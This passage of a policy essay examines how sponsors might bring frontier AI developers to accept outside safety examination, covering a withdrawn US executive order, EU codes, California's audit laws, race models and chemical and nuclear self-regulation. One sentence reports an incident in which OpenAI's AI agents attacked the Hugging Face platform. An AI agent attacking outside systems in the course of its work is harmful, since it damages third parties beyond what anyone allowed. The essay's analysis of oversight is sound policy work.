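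A developer may also claim to know the risks of its model better than any outsider could. It usually does at first, because it has watched the model through months of training. One way to check whether outsiders can catch up is to have both test the same model. Kahn mentions one case in which outsiders reached the same result as the developer. OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute each tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both found it almost as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities.

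An outside examination can be useful even when it only confirms the developer's result, because outsiders can't rely on the developer to publish bad results as readily as good ones. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to involve its staff in the testing, but not to take their word for the outcome, particularly when a bad result would delay a launch.

### The order that President Trump did not sign

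A developer can also refuse a standard by trying to keep it from being offered to anyone. On 21 May 2026, President Trump was due to sign the order under which companies could submit their most advanced models to federal agencies before release. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand, while some of the invited executives were on their way to Washington. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press).

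The press accounts broadly agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had seemed willing to accept the order but then telephoned the president to object. They differ on Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The Washington Post had reported that last-minute calls from all three men convinced Trump not to sign, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an Agence France-Presse report published by Gulf News. Musk called this false and said the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

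Axios, however, reported that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* cited people familiar with the matter as saying the three had persuaded the White House. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the people issuing the denials have an interest in being believed. Nobody has published a record of the calls that would settle their timing. The calls may also have made little difference. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation".

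Companies were free to ignore the order, and the draft stated explicitly that it created no mandatory licence. But Sacks reportedly feared that the review would work like a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Recent events gave these fears some support. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, on grounds of national security. It did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5. A developer could reasonably conclude that officials who get an early look at a model will soon want a say in who may use it, and that they may not treat rivals alike.

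The government was already controlling access to Mythos without the order, which weakens this argument against it. Dropping the order left those informal powers in place. A written procedure with a time limit might have given developers more protection against them, which may be partly why Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the order.

Lobbying of this kind damages a voluntary standard more than an ordinary refusal does. If Meta declines to join a testing programme, OpenAI can still join, and customers can see which of them did. If lobbying stops the programme from starting, willing developers cannot take part and no developer is identified as having refused. In this case the loss was brief. By 2 June the president had issued the pre-release access order, which asked for up to 30 days, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

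### Chinese developers

American opponents of oversight often point to China, as Trump did. They argue that a standard that slows American companies but not Chinese ones will give China the lead. Whether it would depends on how close the Chinese companies are. A 30-day review can let a Chinese rival overtake an American developer only if the rival is less than 30 days behind, although repeated delays could add up if they also slowed work on the next model.

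Chinese developers have mostly stayed out of the European standards. In September 2026, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were on neither the Commission's list for the general-purpose code nor its list for the labelling code. They are hard to call holdouts in the same sense as Meta, because although any provider may sign the general-purpose code at any time, there is no sign that the Commission courted them as it did the large American companies. They may also have less to gain from signing. If Europeans can download a model from a public website, its developer can have many European users without an office or a contract in Europe, and may have little need for good relations with the Commission. Chinese ownership does not itself rule out signing, since the computer maker Lenovo signed both sections of the labelling code.

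Chinese companies have accepted written standards from other sponsors. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, was among the first to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. A Chinese developer's absence from a European list is therefore weak evidence that it rejects safety standards in general, and stronger evidence about which sponsors have some influence over it.

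### Refusing a standard, an examiner or all examination

"Refuser" is too broad a word because developers refuse safety standards for different reasons. A developer may object only to a standard's content, only to the examiner, or to any outside examination. The standard's sponsor can answer the first objection by redrafting the standard and the second by finding another examiner. If a developer rejects all outside examination, the sponsor can only increase the disadvantages of refusing.

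| Company | Accepted | Declined or not listed | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Seoul commitments; safety chapter of the EU code; US government testing; White House accord | Other two chapters of the EU code; EU labelling code | Objects to particular standards |
| Meta | White House commitments of 2023; Seoul commitments; EU labelling code; White House accord | EU AI Pact; EU code for general-purpose AI | Objects to particular standards, and perhaps to examiners it does not choose |
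| Apple | White House commitments of 2023, a year late | EU AI Pact; both EU codes | Too little to tell |

xAI is the easiest to place. It complained loudly about the European code and still signed the chapter most concerned with dangerous models. It was also among the developers in the US Commerce Department's testing programme, although by late May the announcement of that programme had disappeared from the department's website. A company that wanted to keep all outsiders away would hardly have agreed to either.

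Meta's reasons for refusing are harder to identify. It has accepted outside examination on paper several times, but the White House accord lets it hire its own auditor and the Seoul commitments let it decide when to bring in testers. Meta declined the one text in the table that would have committed it to outside evaluation on terms it did not largely control, and the press reports that name xAI in the Commerce Department's programme do not name Meta. This could mean that Meta objects to examiners it cannot choose, or that it had specific legal complaints about one European document, as Kaplan said. An offer of federal testing under strict confidentiality would help to show which explanation is right, because Meta still could not choose the examiner but European law would not be involved.

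Apple has said too little to classify its position without guessing. In 2024 it gave working directly with the authorities as its reason for declining the Pact, but that could mean closer examination than the Pact required or none at all. X also declined the Pact and explained even less. The absence of Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek in Europe does not show their positions either, because a company that never replied to an open invitation has not revealed what it objected to.

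## The view that rewards can bring developers in

Supporters of rewards think that a developer declines outside examination because it would lose more than it gains by accepting, and that a sponsor can change this without compelling anyone. The sponsor only has to make acceptance worth more to Meta than refusal, even if Meta isn't persuaded that the code is well drafted. In the inequality, the reward *R* plus the loss from refusing *L* must exceed the sum of compliance cost *C*, exposure *E* and lost autonomy *A*. Cash worked poorly in the example of the chemical company, whose reluctance came mostly from exposure and lost autonomy. But a sponsor can offer other rewards, some of which reduce exposure directly.

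In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed ways to get every frontier developer audited. In these audits, outside experts would verify a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. The incentives they emphasize most are insurance and government contracts, but they doubt these will be enough and treat a legal requirement as a possible later step.

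### What a sponsor can offer

| Reward | Main effect on the inequality | Developers it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public recognition | Raises *R* | Those without customers who care about it |
| Government contracts for audited developers only | Raises *L* for current suppliers and *R* for would-be suppliers | Those that sell little to governments |
| Better insurance terms | Raises *R* | Those whose customers don't ask about insurance |
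| Safe harbour from liability | Raises *R*, and lowers *E* if it keeps findings out of court | Those that don't expect lawsuits |
| Lighter inspection | Raises *R* | Those that nobody inspects |
| Subsidised testing | Lowers *C* | Those that can easily afford the tests |

Recognition schemes have attracted the most firms where buyers see the label on the product. About 16,000 businesses take part in Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient products, according to Coglianese and Nash. Only about 4,100 organisations take part in the European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, which recognises how an organisation manages its environmental effects and is open to applicants worldwide. A safety label on an AI model might similarly help a hospital choose between two products. But if all the leading developers had the label, it would no longer help the hospital choose among them, and each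 developer would value it mainly to avoid being the only one without it.

Government contracts are a stronger incentive because a developer that refuses an audit can lose a sale to one that accepts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive work such as health care and defence. The buyer would state which risks the auditor must cover, how thorough the audit must be and what accreditation the auditor needs. They describe this as a possible middle ground between requiring audits across the whole industry and taking no action.

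Insurance would work less directly. Insurers wrote many business policies without frontier AI in mind, so it is often unclear whether the policies cover harm caused by an AI system. Some insurers have started to exclude such harm, while others sell special cover for it. Suppose a hospital has to buy separate cover because its main policy excludes harm caused by AI. If that cover costs less when an outsider has audited the model, the hospital has a reason to prefer audited models, and the developer has a reason to get an audit.

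Brundage and colleagues want governments to speed this up. Insurers often need official approval for a new exclusion, and the largest may be tempted to put off the decision, so governments should settle pending requests quickly. Governments should also require their own AI suppliers to carry explicit cover for AI risks. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI systems than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers can learn from past claims how often chatbots give customers wrong information, but they have no such record for a catastrophe, the main concern of many safety standards.

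Recognition, contracts and insurance all depend on customers, so they have little effect on a developer that isn't trying to win any. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., an AI company that does not prioritize selling to businesses or even releasing products. A company that plans to build a far more capable model before it sells anything gains very little now from the confidence of a potential customer such as a hospital. Developers that have customers may still see a short-term advantage in cutting corners on safety.

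Lighter inspection has a different limit, since a regulator can only reduce inspections it already carries out. The EU can offer signatories of its code less scrutiny because it has a law to enforce, but an American agency with no power to inspect AI developers couldn't make a similar offer.

The price of testing is unlikely to stop a frontier developer from taking part. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. That sum is trivial for OpenAI, though large for a small non-profit. An outside subsidy would probably do more to make the examiner independent than to make the developer willing to take part. In June 2026, Anthropic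 called for government money or pooled funds so that evaluators need not depend on any one developer.

### A liability shield in return for an audit

A safe harbour could be worth much more to a developer than recognition or free tests. Someone who sues a developer for negligence normally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. The legislature could tell courts to presume that an audited developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption.

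Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection of this kind in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a model and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it even with the best available practices.

An invented example shows what could go wrong. A developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost it $5 billion in court, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. Spending $40 million a year on precautions would halve that chance and save it $50 million in expected damages, so it takes the precautions. Its expected cost is then $90 million a year, with $40 million for precautions and $50 million for lawsuits.

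Now the legislature offers the developer a shield that halves its chance of losing in court, in return for a $2 million audit that does not check the precautions. With the shield, the same precautions save only $25 million in expected damages, so the developer accepts the audit and drops the precautions. Its expected cost falls to $52 million, and the chance of an accident doubles from 1 per cent to 2.

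A thorough audit could have prevented this. Suppose the audit costs $5 million and the developer keeps the shield only if the auditor finds the precautions in place. The developer would pay $5 million for the audit, $40 million for the precautions and an expected $25 million in damages, or $70 million in total. That is $20 million less than it paid without any shield, so it would accept unless avoiding exposure and keeping its autonomy were worth more than that to it. Even then, the developer would be consenting partly because people injured by the model would collect damages less often than before.

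Brundage and colleagues are more favourable to a safe harbour for auditors. An auditor might decline to examine the riskiest models because a developer could sue it over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who follow accepted practices, as long as the protection does not leave both developer and auditor free of liability for the same harm. A developer can offer some of this protection by promising in a contract not to retaliate.

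### What California enacted

California's legislators considered offering AI developers liability protection in exchange for outside examination, but dropped the idea. Under a 2025 draft of SB 813, the state's Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had exercised reasonable care. Legislators had removed this presumption by January 2026, according to the digests of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and another bill on AI audits, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026.

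By then, the bill let a developer get its model certified, but the certificate no longer brought the presumption in court. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, the bill's sponsor, still said that the bill aligned business incentives with safety.

Legislators also considered rewarding developers with recognition. The June 2026 version of the bill would have created a commission to write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, thought this would give the better developers a credible way to show they exceeded the minimum, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected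 that seven commissioners could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The final text included neither the commission nor the advanced standard.

The enacted law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations". These are auditors the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. The agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

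A developer that hires such an auditor therefore benefits from the state only indirectly. The state has checked the auditor's competence, so the auditor's report may impress customers, investors or insurers. The audit can also help a little in court. If somebody sues over harm from the model, the fact that a qualifying audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and the judge or jury decides how much weight to give it.

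The Assembly committee proposed that wording in July 2026, among changes meant to address comments from various groups. It protects developers much less than the 2025 presumption did, because the injured person no longer has a presumption to overcome. An audit may even hurt the developer, since nothing in SB 813 prevents the person suing from obtaining the auditor's report. An American company that passed up an environmental certificate because it feared what auditors might write down would have the same reason to avoid an audit under SB 813.

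AB 1405 does more to address distrust of the examiner. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They must avoid financial ties that could bias them, and the state can remove them from the register for misconduct. Business groups had argued that auditors needed credentials, a duty of confidentiality and consequences for bad work. The register meets part of that demand, so it should lower *E* somewhat.

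Legislators also relaxed one of the rules on independence. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. A developer may be more comfortable with an auditor who hopes to work for it later, but outsiders have less reason to trust that auditor's report.

These laws will eventually help show whether developers have been refusing audits mainly because they cannot find qualified auditors. If that is the main reason, more developers should volunteer once the register opens.

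### Rewards and sanctions in a model of an AI race

Without data on how AI developers respond to rewards, some researchers use mathematical models. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modeled two companies racing to build a technology for a large prize. In each round, a company either follows safety precautions, which takes money and time, or ignores them and moves faster. A company that wins by ignoring precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. Over time, companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

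Suppose that an unsafe company moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one, and that the prize is so large that other gains and costs hardly matter. If the prize per round at the safe speed is worth 1, two safe companies each expect 0.5, because each has an even chance of winning. Two unsafe companies finish sooner, so each expects 0.75 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Two safe companies are therefore better off than two unsafe ones whenever the risk of disaster is above one third.

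But each company has to consider that its rival may behave differently. If a company thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, being safe gets it 0.5 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of 0.25. Being unsafe gets it 1.5 against a safe rival and 0.75 against an unsafe one, an average of 1.125, again multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Being safe therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 78 per cent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, both companies would do better if both were safe, yet companies that copy successful ones tend to become unsafe. Han and colleagues concentrate on this range because incentives could help there.

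In one model, the companies themselves hand out the incentives. A safe company can give up some of its own speed to slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or to speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Sanctions severe enough to halt the unsafe company made safety the better choice throughout the range of risk considered, but they also halted the company imposing them. Sanctions could also slow development where the risk was low enough that everyone would have been better off going fast. Rewards did not have that drawback, and in several scenarios they made development both safe and faster.

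The reward may have to be very large, however. In the example, safety becomes the better bet only when two safe companies that reward each other reach 4.5 times their normal speed multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk of disaster is 70 per cent, they have to move 1.35 times as fast as normal. If it is 50 per cent, the figure rises to 2.25 times, well above the unsafe company's speed. A safe company facing an unsafe rival gets no help in the model, because only a safe rival can reward it.

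A government could do better, since it could reward a safe company whatever its rival did. The reward would only have to make up for the time that safety takes, perhaps through quicker approvals or access to computing power. This suggests that if a developer refuses standards mainly because it fears losing the race, the reward should save it time. Among the rewards in the table, lighter inspection comes closest to doing so.

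Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to voluntary standards. In the model, companies can see whether a rival took precautions in the previous round. In practice, outsiders often need an examination to find that out, so a sponsor cannot safely reward the conduct of a developer that refuses one. Disasters in the model also harm only the company that took the risk. If they killed bystanders, society might prefer safety even where the companies would earn more in total by moving fast.

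### How to pay the examiners

A reward can persuade a developer to accept an examiner who then finds no problems because the examiner has no financial incentive to find them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to study this problem. In its version, governments license private regulators, and AI companies must hire one. Because hiring is compulsory, the study provides little evidence about whether companies would volunteer, but voluntary auditors must be paid too, so the same problem could arise.

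A regulator in the model decides whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies see its choice before they decide how safe to be. A government could pay the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, or it could use what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, which pay the regulator unless it misses unsafe conduct it should have caught.

Suppose that good detection costs a regulator 1 unit per company and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, and that the government pays a bounty of 3 for each one caught. While companies are unsafe, a regulator that invests in good detection expects 1.8 in bounties per company, for a profit of 0.8. The companies then start behaving safely to avoid being caught, so the regulator collects no more bounties and loses 1 unit per company. It stops investing, and when the companies notice, they become unsafe again.

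Under vigilant incentives with the same payment, the good regulator keeps 2 units for each company it deters from being unsafe. If it stops investing in detection, the companies become unsafe, it fails to catch them, and it loses the payment. The regulator therefore gains from good detection as long as companies respond to it. This works only if the government can find out what the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues also advise against very generous payments in most cases, because these lead regulators to slow down companies that pose little risk.

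California's payment rule falls between these schemes. When the agency designates auditors, it must consider whether they meet a condition that allows developers to pay them market rates but bars any payment that depends on the result. The condition rules out both bounties and bonuses for favourable reports. An auditor that misses a danger keeps its fee, but the agency can revoke its designation for incompetence if somebody discovers the mistake.

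### Performance Track

The fullest practical test of rewards was Performance Track, the US Environmental Protection Agency's main voluntary programme for many years. Its members received public recognition and a low priority for routine inspections, and some qualified for more relaxed rules on hazardous waste. The programme combined two of the rewards that people now propose for AI developers.

At its peak in 2008, the programme had about 575 members out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities, Coglianese and Nash report. Even if only 200,000 facilities were eligible, that is fewer than 3 in 1,000. Members surveyed considered the rewards quite small. By its Inspector General's count, the agency spent about $352 million on all its voluntary programmes in 2006, including advertising, recruitment and grants.

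Performance Track had problems with its membership as well as its size. The Inspector General, who audits the agency from within the government, found that some of these supposed leaders had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector. Many members had also failed to meet the commitments they made when they joined.

Offering lighter inspection as a reward can attract the facilities most likely to break the rules. Suppose inspectors visit each of two facilities twice a year, and any violation they find costs the facility $50,000. A careful facility has a 5 per cent chance of a fine at each visit, so avoiding both visits is worth $5,000 a year. A careless one has a 40 per cent chance, so avoiding them is worth $40,000. If joining costs $20,000, only the careless facility has a financial reason to join. Nobody has shown that poor performers got into Performance Track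 this way, but the possibility is a reason to check applicants carefully before offering AI developers lighter inspection.

Supporters of rewards can fairly reply that Performance Track offered only small rewards, so its low membership does not show what large ones would do. The low membership is still some evidence that a plaque and fewer inspections will not be enough, and it raises the question of why governments don't offer more.

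### The participation paradox in a small industry

A large reward on easy terms would often reward firms for what they already do. Governments therefore attach strict conditions to large rewards. This leads to the participation paradox, in which a programme can get more from each member but achieve less overall because fewer firms join. Suppose 10,000 factories could join a pollution programme. With a small reward and easy terms, 500 join and each cuts its emissions by 2 tonnes, for a total of 1,000 tonnes. With a large reward and strict terms, 40 join and each cuts 20 tonnes, for a total of 800 tonnes.

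The obvious way out of the paradox is to offer the large reward on easy terms. In AI, that could mean giving developers broad protection in return for a shallow audit, which Brundage and colleagues warn against. A sponsor that refuses to reward empty promises will have trouble filling its programme, so the paradox is partly a sign that governments are doing their job.

However, frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which weakens the comparison with factories. A government can negotiate with each developer directly and write entry terms that it knows five or six companies can meet. It can also offer each member a much larger reward than an agency dealing with hundreds of thousands of factories could.

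The small number of developers also gives each one more bargaining power, because a single refusal matters so much. A government that has signed up five companies may soften its terms to get the sixth, and the other five can then ask for the same treatment. The government may also struggle to withhold its biggest reward. If an army relies on one company's model, refusing to renew the contract until the company accepts an audit would hurt the army as well.

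Rewards therefore seem most likely to work on a developer that already wants what the sponsor can offer and objects only moderately to being examined, such as a company that hopes to sell to hospitals and worries mainly about incompetent auditors. Even all six rewards in the table would not persuade a company that sells nothing and wants nobody inside its laboratory.

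## The view that developers will bind themselves and police each other

A developer that no sponsor can pay to accept oversight may still restrain itself if its rivals do the same. On this view, companies resent rules that others write but keep promises they chose to make, as long as their competitors make the same promises and somebody punishes cheats. In terms of the inequality, a developer gives up less autonomy (*A*) under a promise it helped to write than under a government's standard. It also loses more by refusing (*L*), because rivals who would have held back may stop doing so.

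The idea is most attractive when developers are racing each other. A developer may want to spend three more months testing a model but skip the tests only because it expects its rivals to skip theirs. Such a company already believes testing is worthwhile and needs confidence that the others will test too. An agreement among the companies might provide that confidence more easily than a law.

### Adding promises to the race

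*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the earlier model of two companies racing for a prize. In that model, an unsafe company moves faster than a safe one but may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

Suppose an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The prize is *B*, and a safe company needs *W* rounds to reach it. The table gives a company's expected payoff per round in units of *B*/*W*, leaving out the much smaller sums it earns and spends along the way.

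| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe company | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An unsafe company competing against a safe one gets 1.5 if it avoids disaster, but it has only a 40 per cent chance of doing so, so its expected payoff is 0.6. Two unsafe companies split that amount and expect 0.3 each. Both would be better off if both were safe, yet each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does.

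At this speed, as in the earlier version of the model, the conflict arises only when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Two formulas give the range for other speeds, where *s* is the speed of an unsafe company and *p* is its risk of disaster. Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if (1 − *p*)*s*/2 is below 1/2, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. For a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, being safe is the better choice if 3(1 − *p*)*s*/4 is below 1/4, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

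The range depends heavily on how much time safety takes. If cutting corners makes a company 10 per cent faster, the conflict exists when the risk of disaster is between 9 and 70 per cent. If it makes a company three times as fast, the range is 67 to 89 per cent, and below 67 per cent two companies would both do better if they both cut corners.

Whether a promise needs a penalty behind it also depends on where the risk falls in the range. A company that is certain its rival will be safe still gains by being unsafe if (1 − *p*)*s* is above 1/2, which at a speed of 1.5 means a risk below 67 per cent. Each company would then like the other to keep its promise while breaking its own, so a penalty is needed. Above 67 per cent, a company would rather be safe if its rival is, so a promise is enough if each company believes the other's. Han and colleagues do not divide the range in this way, but the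 division follows from their payoffs.

In their version, each company decides before the race whether to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both companies make it. If one offers to commit and the other refuses, the company that offered then behaves unsafely. At a 60 per cent risk of disaster, a company that refuses therefore gets 0.3 instead of the 0.6 it would have got against a cautious rival, while two companies that commit and keep their word get 0.5 each.

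A company could also commit and then cheat. Its rival sees this and, in later rounds, cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. Doing so also slows the rival from 1 to 0.7, but it still finishes first and takes the whole prize, so the cheater gets nothing.

Cheats do better when punishing them slows the punisher more. If a company has to give up all of its speed to slow a cheat by the same amount, it stops, and the cheat reaches the prize at a speed of 0.5 with a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The cheat's expected payoff is then 0.2, which is less than it would have got by keeping its word, but the company that punished it gets nothing. Han and colleagues found that some cheats can survive under these conditions.

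They also tried leaving the punishment to an outside body, such as the European Union, and got similar results. Even a milder penalty that cut cheats' speed from 1.5 to 1 helped somewhat, because a cheat then has no advantage over a safe company and still risks disaster.

The freedom to refuse matters most when the risk is low. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, two unsafe companies each expect a payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.5 if both are safe, so they refuse to commit and nobody punishes them. A regulator that punished all unsafe conduct would make both companies worse off, and it would need to know the risk in advance to avoid doing so. Han and colleagues therefore recommend voluntary commitments as a way to get safety when it benefits the companies without forcing it on them when it doesn't.

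### What the model leaves out

That recommendation is much weaker if a disaster also hurts people outside the race. At a 20 per cent risk, each company gains 0.1 because both refused to commit, while everyone else faces the danger without a say in the decision. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that their results for a race without promises still held when the competitors shared the damage. But that finding doesn't cover the public's losses, which are not part of any company's payoff.

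In the model, a promise also depends largely on a threat. Companies that would otherwise be safe deter refusal by threatening to race against any company that refuses. With five developers and the same speed and risk as before, each expects 0.2 if all are safe and 0.12 if all are unsafe. If one refuses and the other four carry out their threat, all five are unsafe. The chance that at least one has a disaster then rises from 60 per cent, with only the refuser taking risks, to about 99 per cent, assuming the risks are independent.

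The threat does no harm if it persuades every developer to commit. But a developer may refuse on its lawyers' advice or because it distrusts an examiner, and the others must then either carry out the threat and endanger the public or admit they were bluffing. A developer that sincerely fears a catastrophe would be reluctant to follow through, and its rivals probably know that.

The assumption that companies can see each other's shortcuts is also a problem here, because AI developers do most of their work in private. Even if they caught a company cheating, they could do little more than publish the evidence or stop sharing safety research, and neither would cut that company's speed by two thirds. Two other dangerous industries had tried to police themselves before anyone made such promises about AI, and only one of them had solved these problems.

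### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the entire chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. A careful company could lose the public's trust because of a careless competitor, so it had a selfish reason to want that competitor to improve.

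The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes covered what companies should do but not how much pollution they should cut. Each company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it set its own target, and using less office paper might have counted.

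Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association did not require anyone else to check it. Its stated policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules were part of the reason, because they often limit how far competitors can penalise each other for breaking a collective agreement.

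The association relied on embarrassment and teaching instead. It held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where leading companies could find the laggards and offer help. A chief executive might clean up a plant to avoid looking bad in front of peers, or because somebody had shown the company a cheaper way to reduce waste. Supporters of self-regulation hoped new habits would spread this way, without formal penalties.

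King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, using public reports of toxic releases from 3,606 American chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others in the same line of business, adjusting for size. Member companies tended to be larger and better known than nonmembers, and to pollute more than others in their sector.

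One would expect that pattern if companies used the programme as protection. After an accident, a member could cite Responsible Care as proof that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compare such a programme to a smoke screen, because it makes good and bad companies look alike. But the pattern also fits a more innocent explanation, which is that dirty companies have the most to learn from other members.

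Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members after they joined. In some of King and Lenox's calculations, members improved more slowly, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. Responsible Care may have helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it, but the programme was meant to change its members.

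These comparisons are weak because companies chose whether to join. If those struggling to cut pollution joined to get help, they might have improved slowly even though the programme was helping them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for plants that became members for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. A company usually joins as a whole, so pressure on one plant can bring in all the others. For example, if Dow Chemical joined because of local pressure in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant became a member too, although nothing had changed there.

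Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that plants owned by Responsible Care members did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the calculation, members' air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to the others, enough to cancel about a year of the usual progress. In a later analysis of 3,278 plants, they found that members' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 per cent higher than that of comparable plants.

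The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it clean up in Louisiana. If it does help, the method should make membership look better than it was, so this assumption is unlikely to explain the poor results. Both studies measured only toxic releases, but Responsible Care also covered emergency planning and the safe transport of chemicals, where members may have done better. The association began to require outside certification in 2002, so the results apply to the programme's original design.

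That design did not meet the two conditions that the race model assumes. Competitors and the public had little reliable information about who was keeping the promise, and a company that broke it could expect an offer of help.

### Inspectors in the nuclear industry

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The Institute inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The industry's mutual insurer considers the Institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can cost a company money even if the public never hears about it.

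The Institute could also turn to a regulator. King and Lenox report that it twice chose to show its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, and that the Commission ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the Institute, called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He judged the Institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

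Inspectors from other power companies knew what to look for, and a company that ignored them risked losing the right to run its plant. In the model's terms, members could see violations, and an outside body with power over violators punished them. No company had to slow itself down or publicly accuse a competitor to enforce the promises.

The nuclear industry also had an easier problem. It had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and government regulation limited competition between them. A power company that closed a reactor for repairs did not usually lose its customers to a less careful one, so competition did little to reward unsafe conduct. A serious accident would also ruin the company's own reactor. A chemical company's toxic releases, by contrast, mostly harmed its neighbours. They affected the company mainly through its reputation, which a trade association could try to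 improve with publicity.

Rees's verdict deserves some caution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers with no non-members for comparison. The Commission was also regulating the same reactors, so its effect is hard to separate from the Institute's. King and Lenox conclude from the two cases that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". Outsiders have no stake in the competition between firms, but they need to know what happens inside the firms to punish the right one.

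Frontier AI has about as few companies as the nuclear industry and more intense competition than the chemical industry. A disaster may also harm someone other than the developer that caused it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AI developers have a good chance of copying the nuclear industry's success if it came mainly from the industry's small size, but a much worse chance if it came from having members who were not racing each other and a regulator that backed the inspectors.

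### The Frontier Model Forum and the embedded evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the AI industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders wanted the Forum to advance safety research, identify good practices and share knowledge with governments and others, but they did not make it responsible for inspecting its members.

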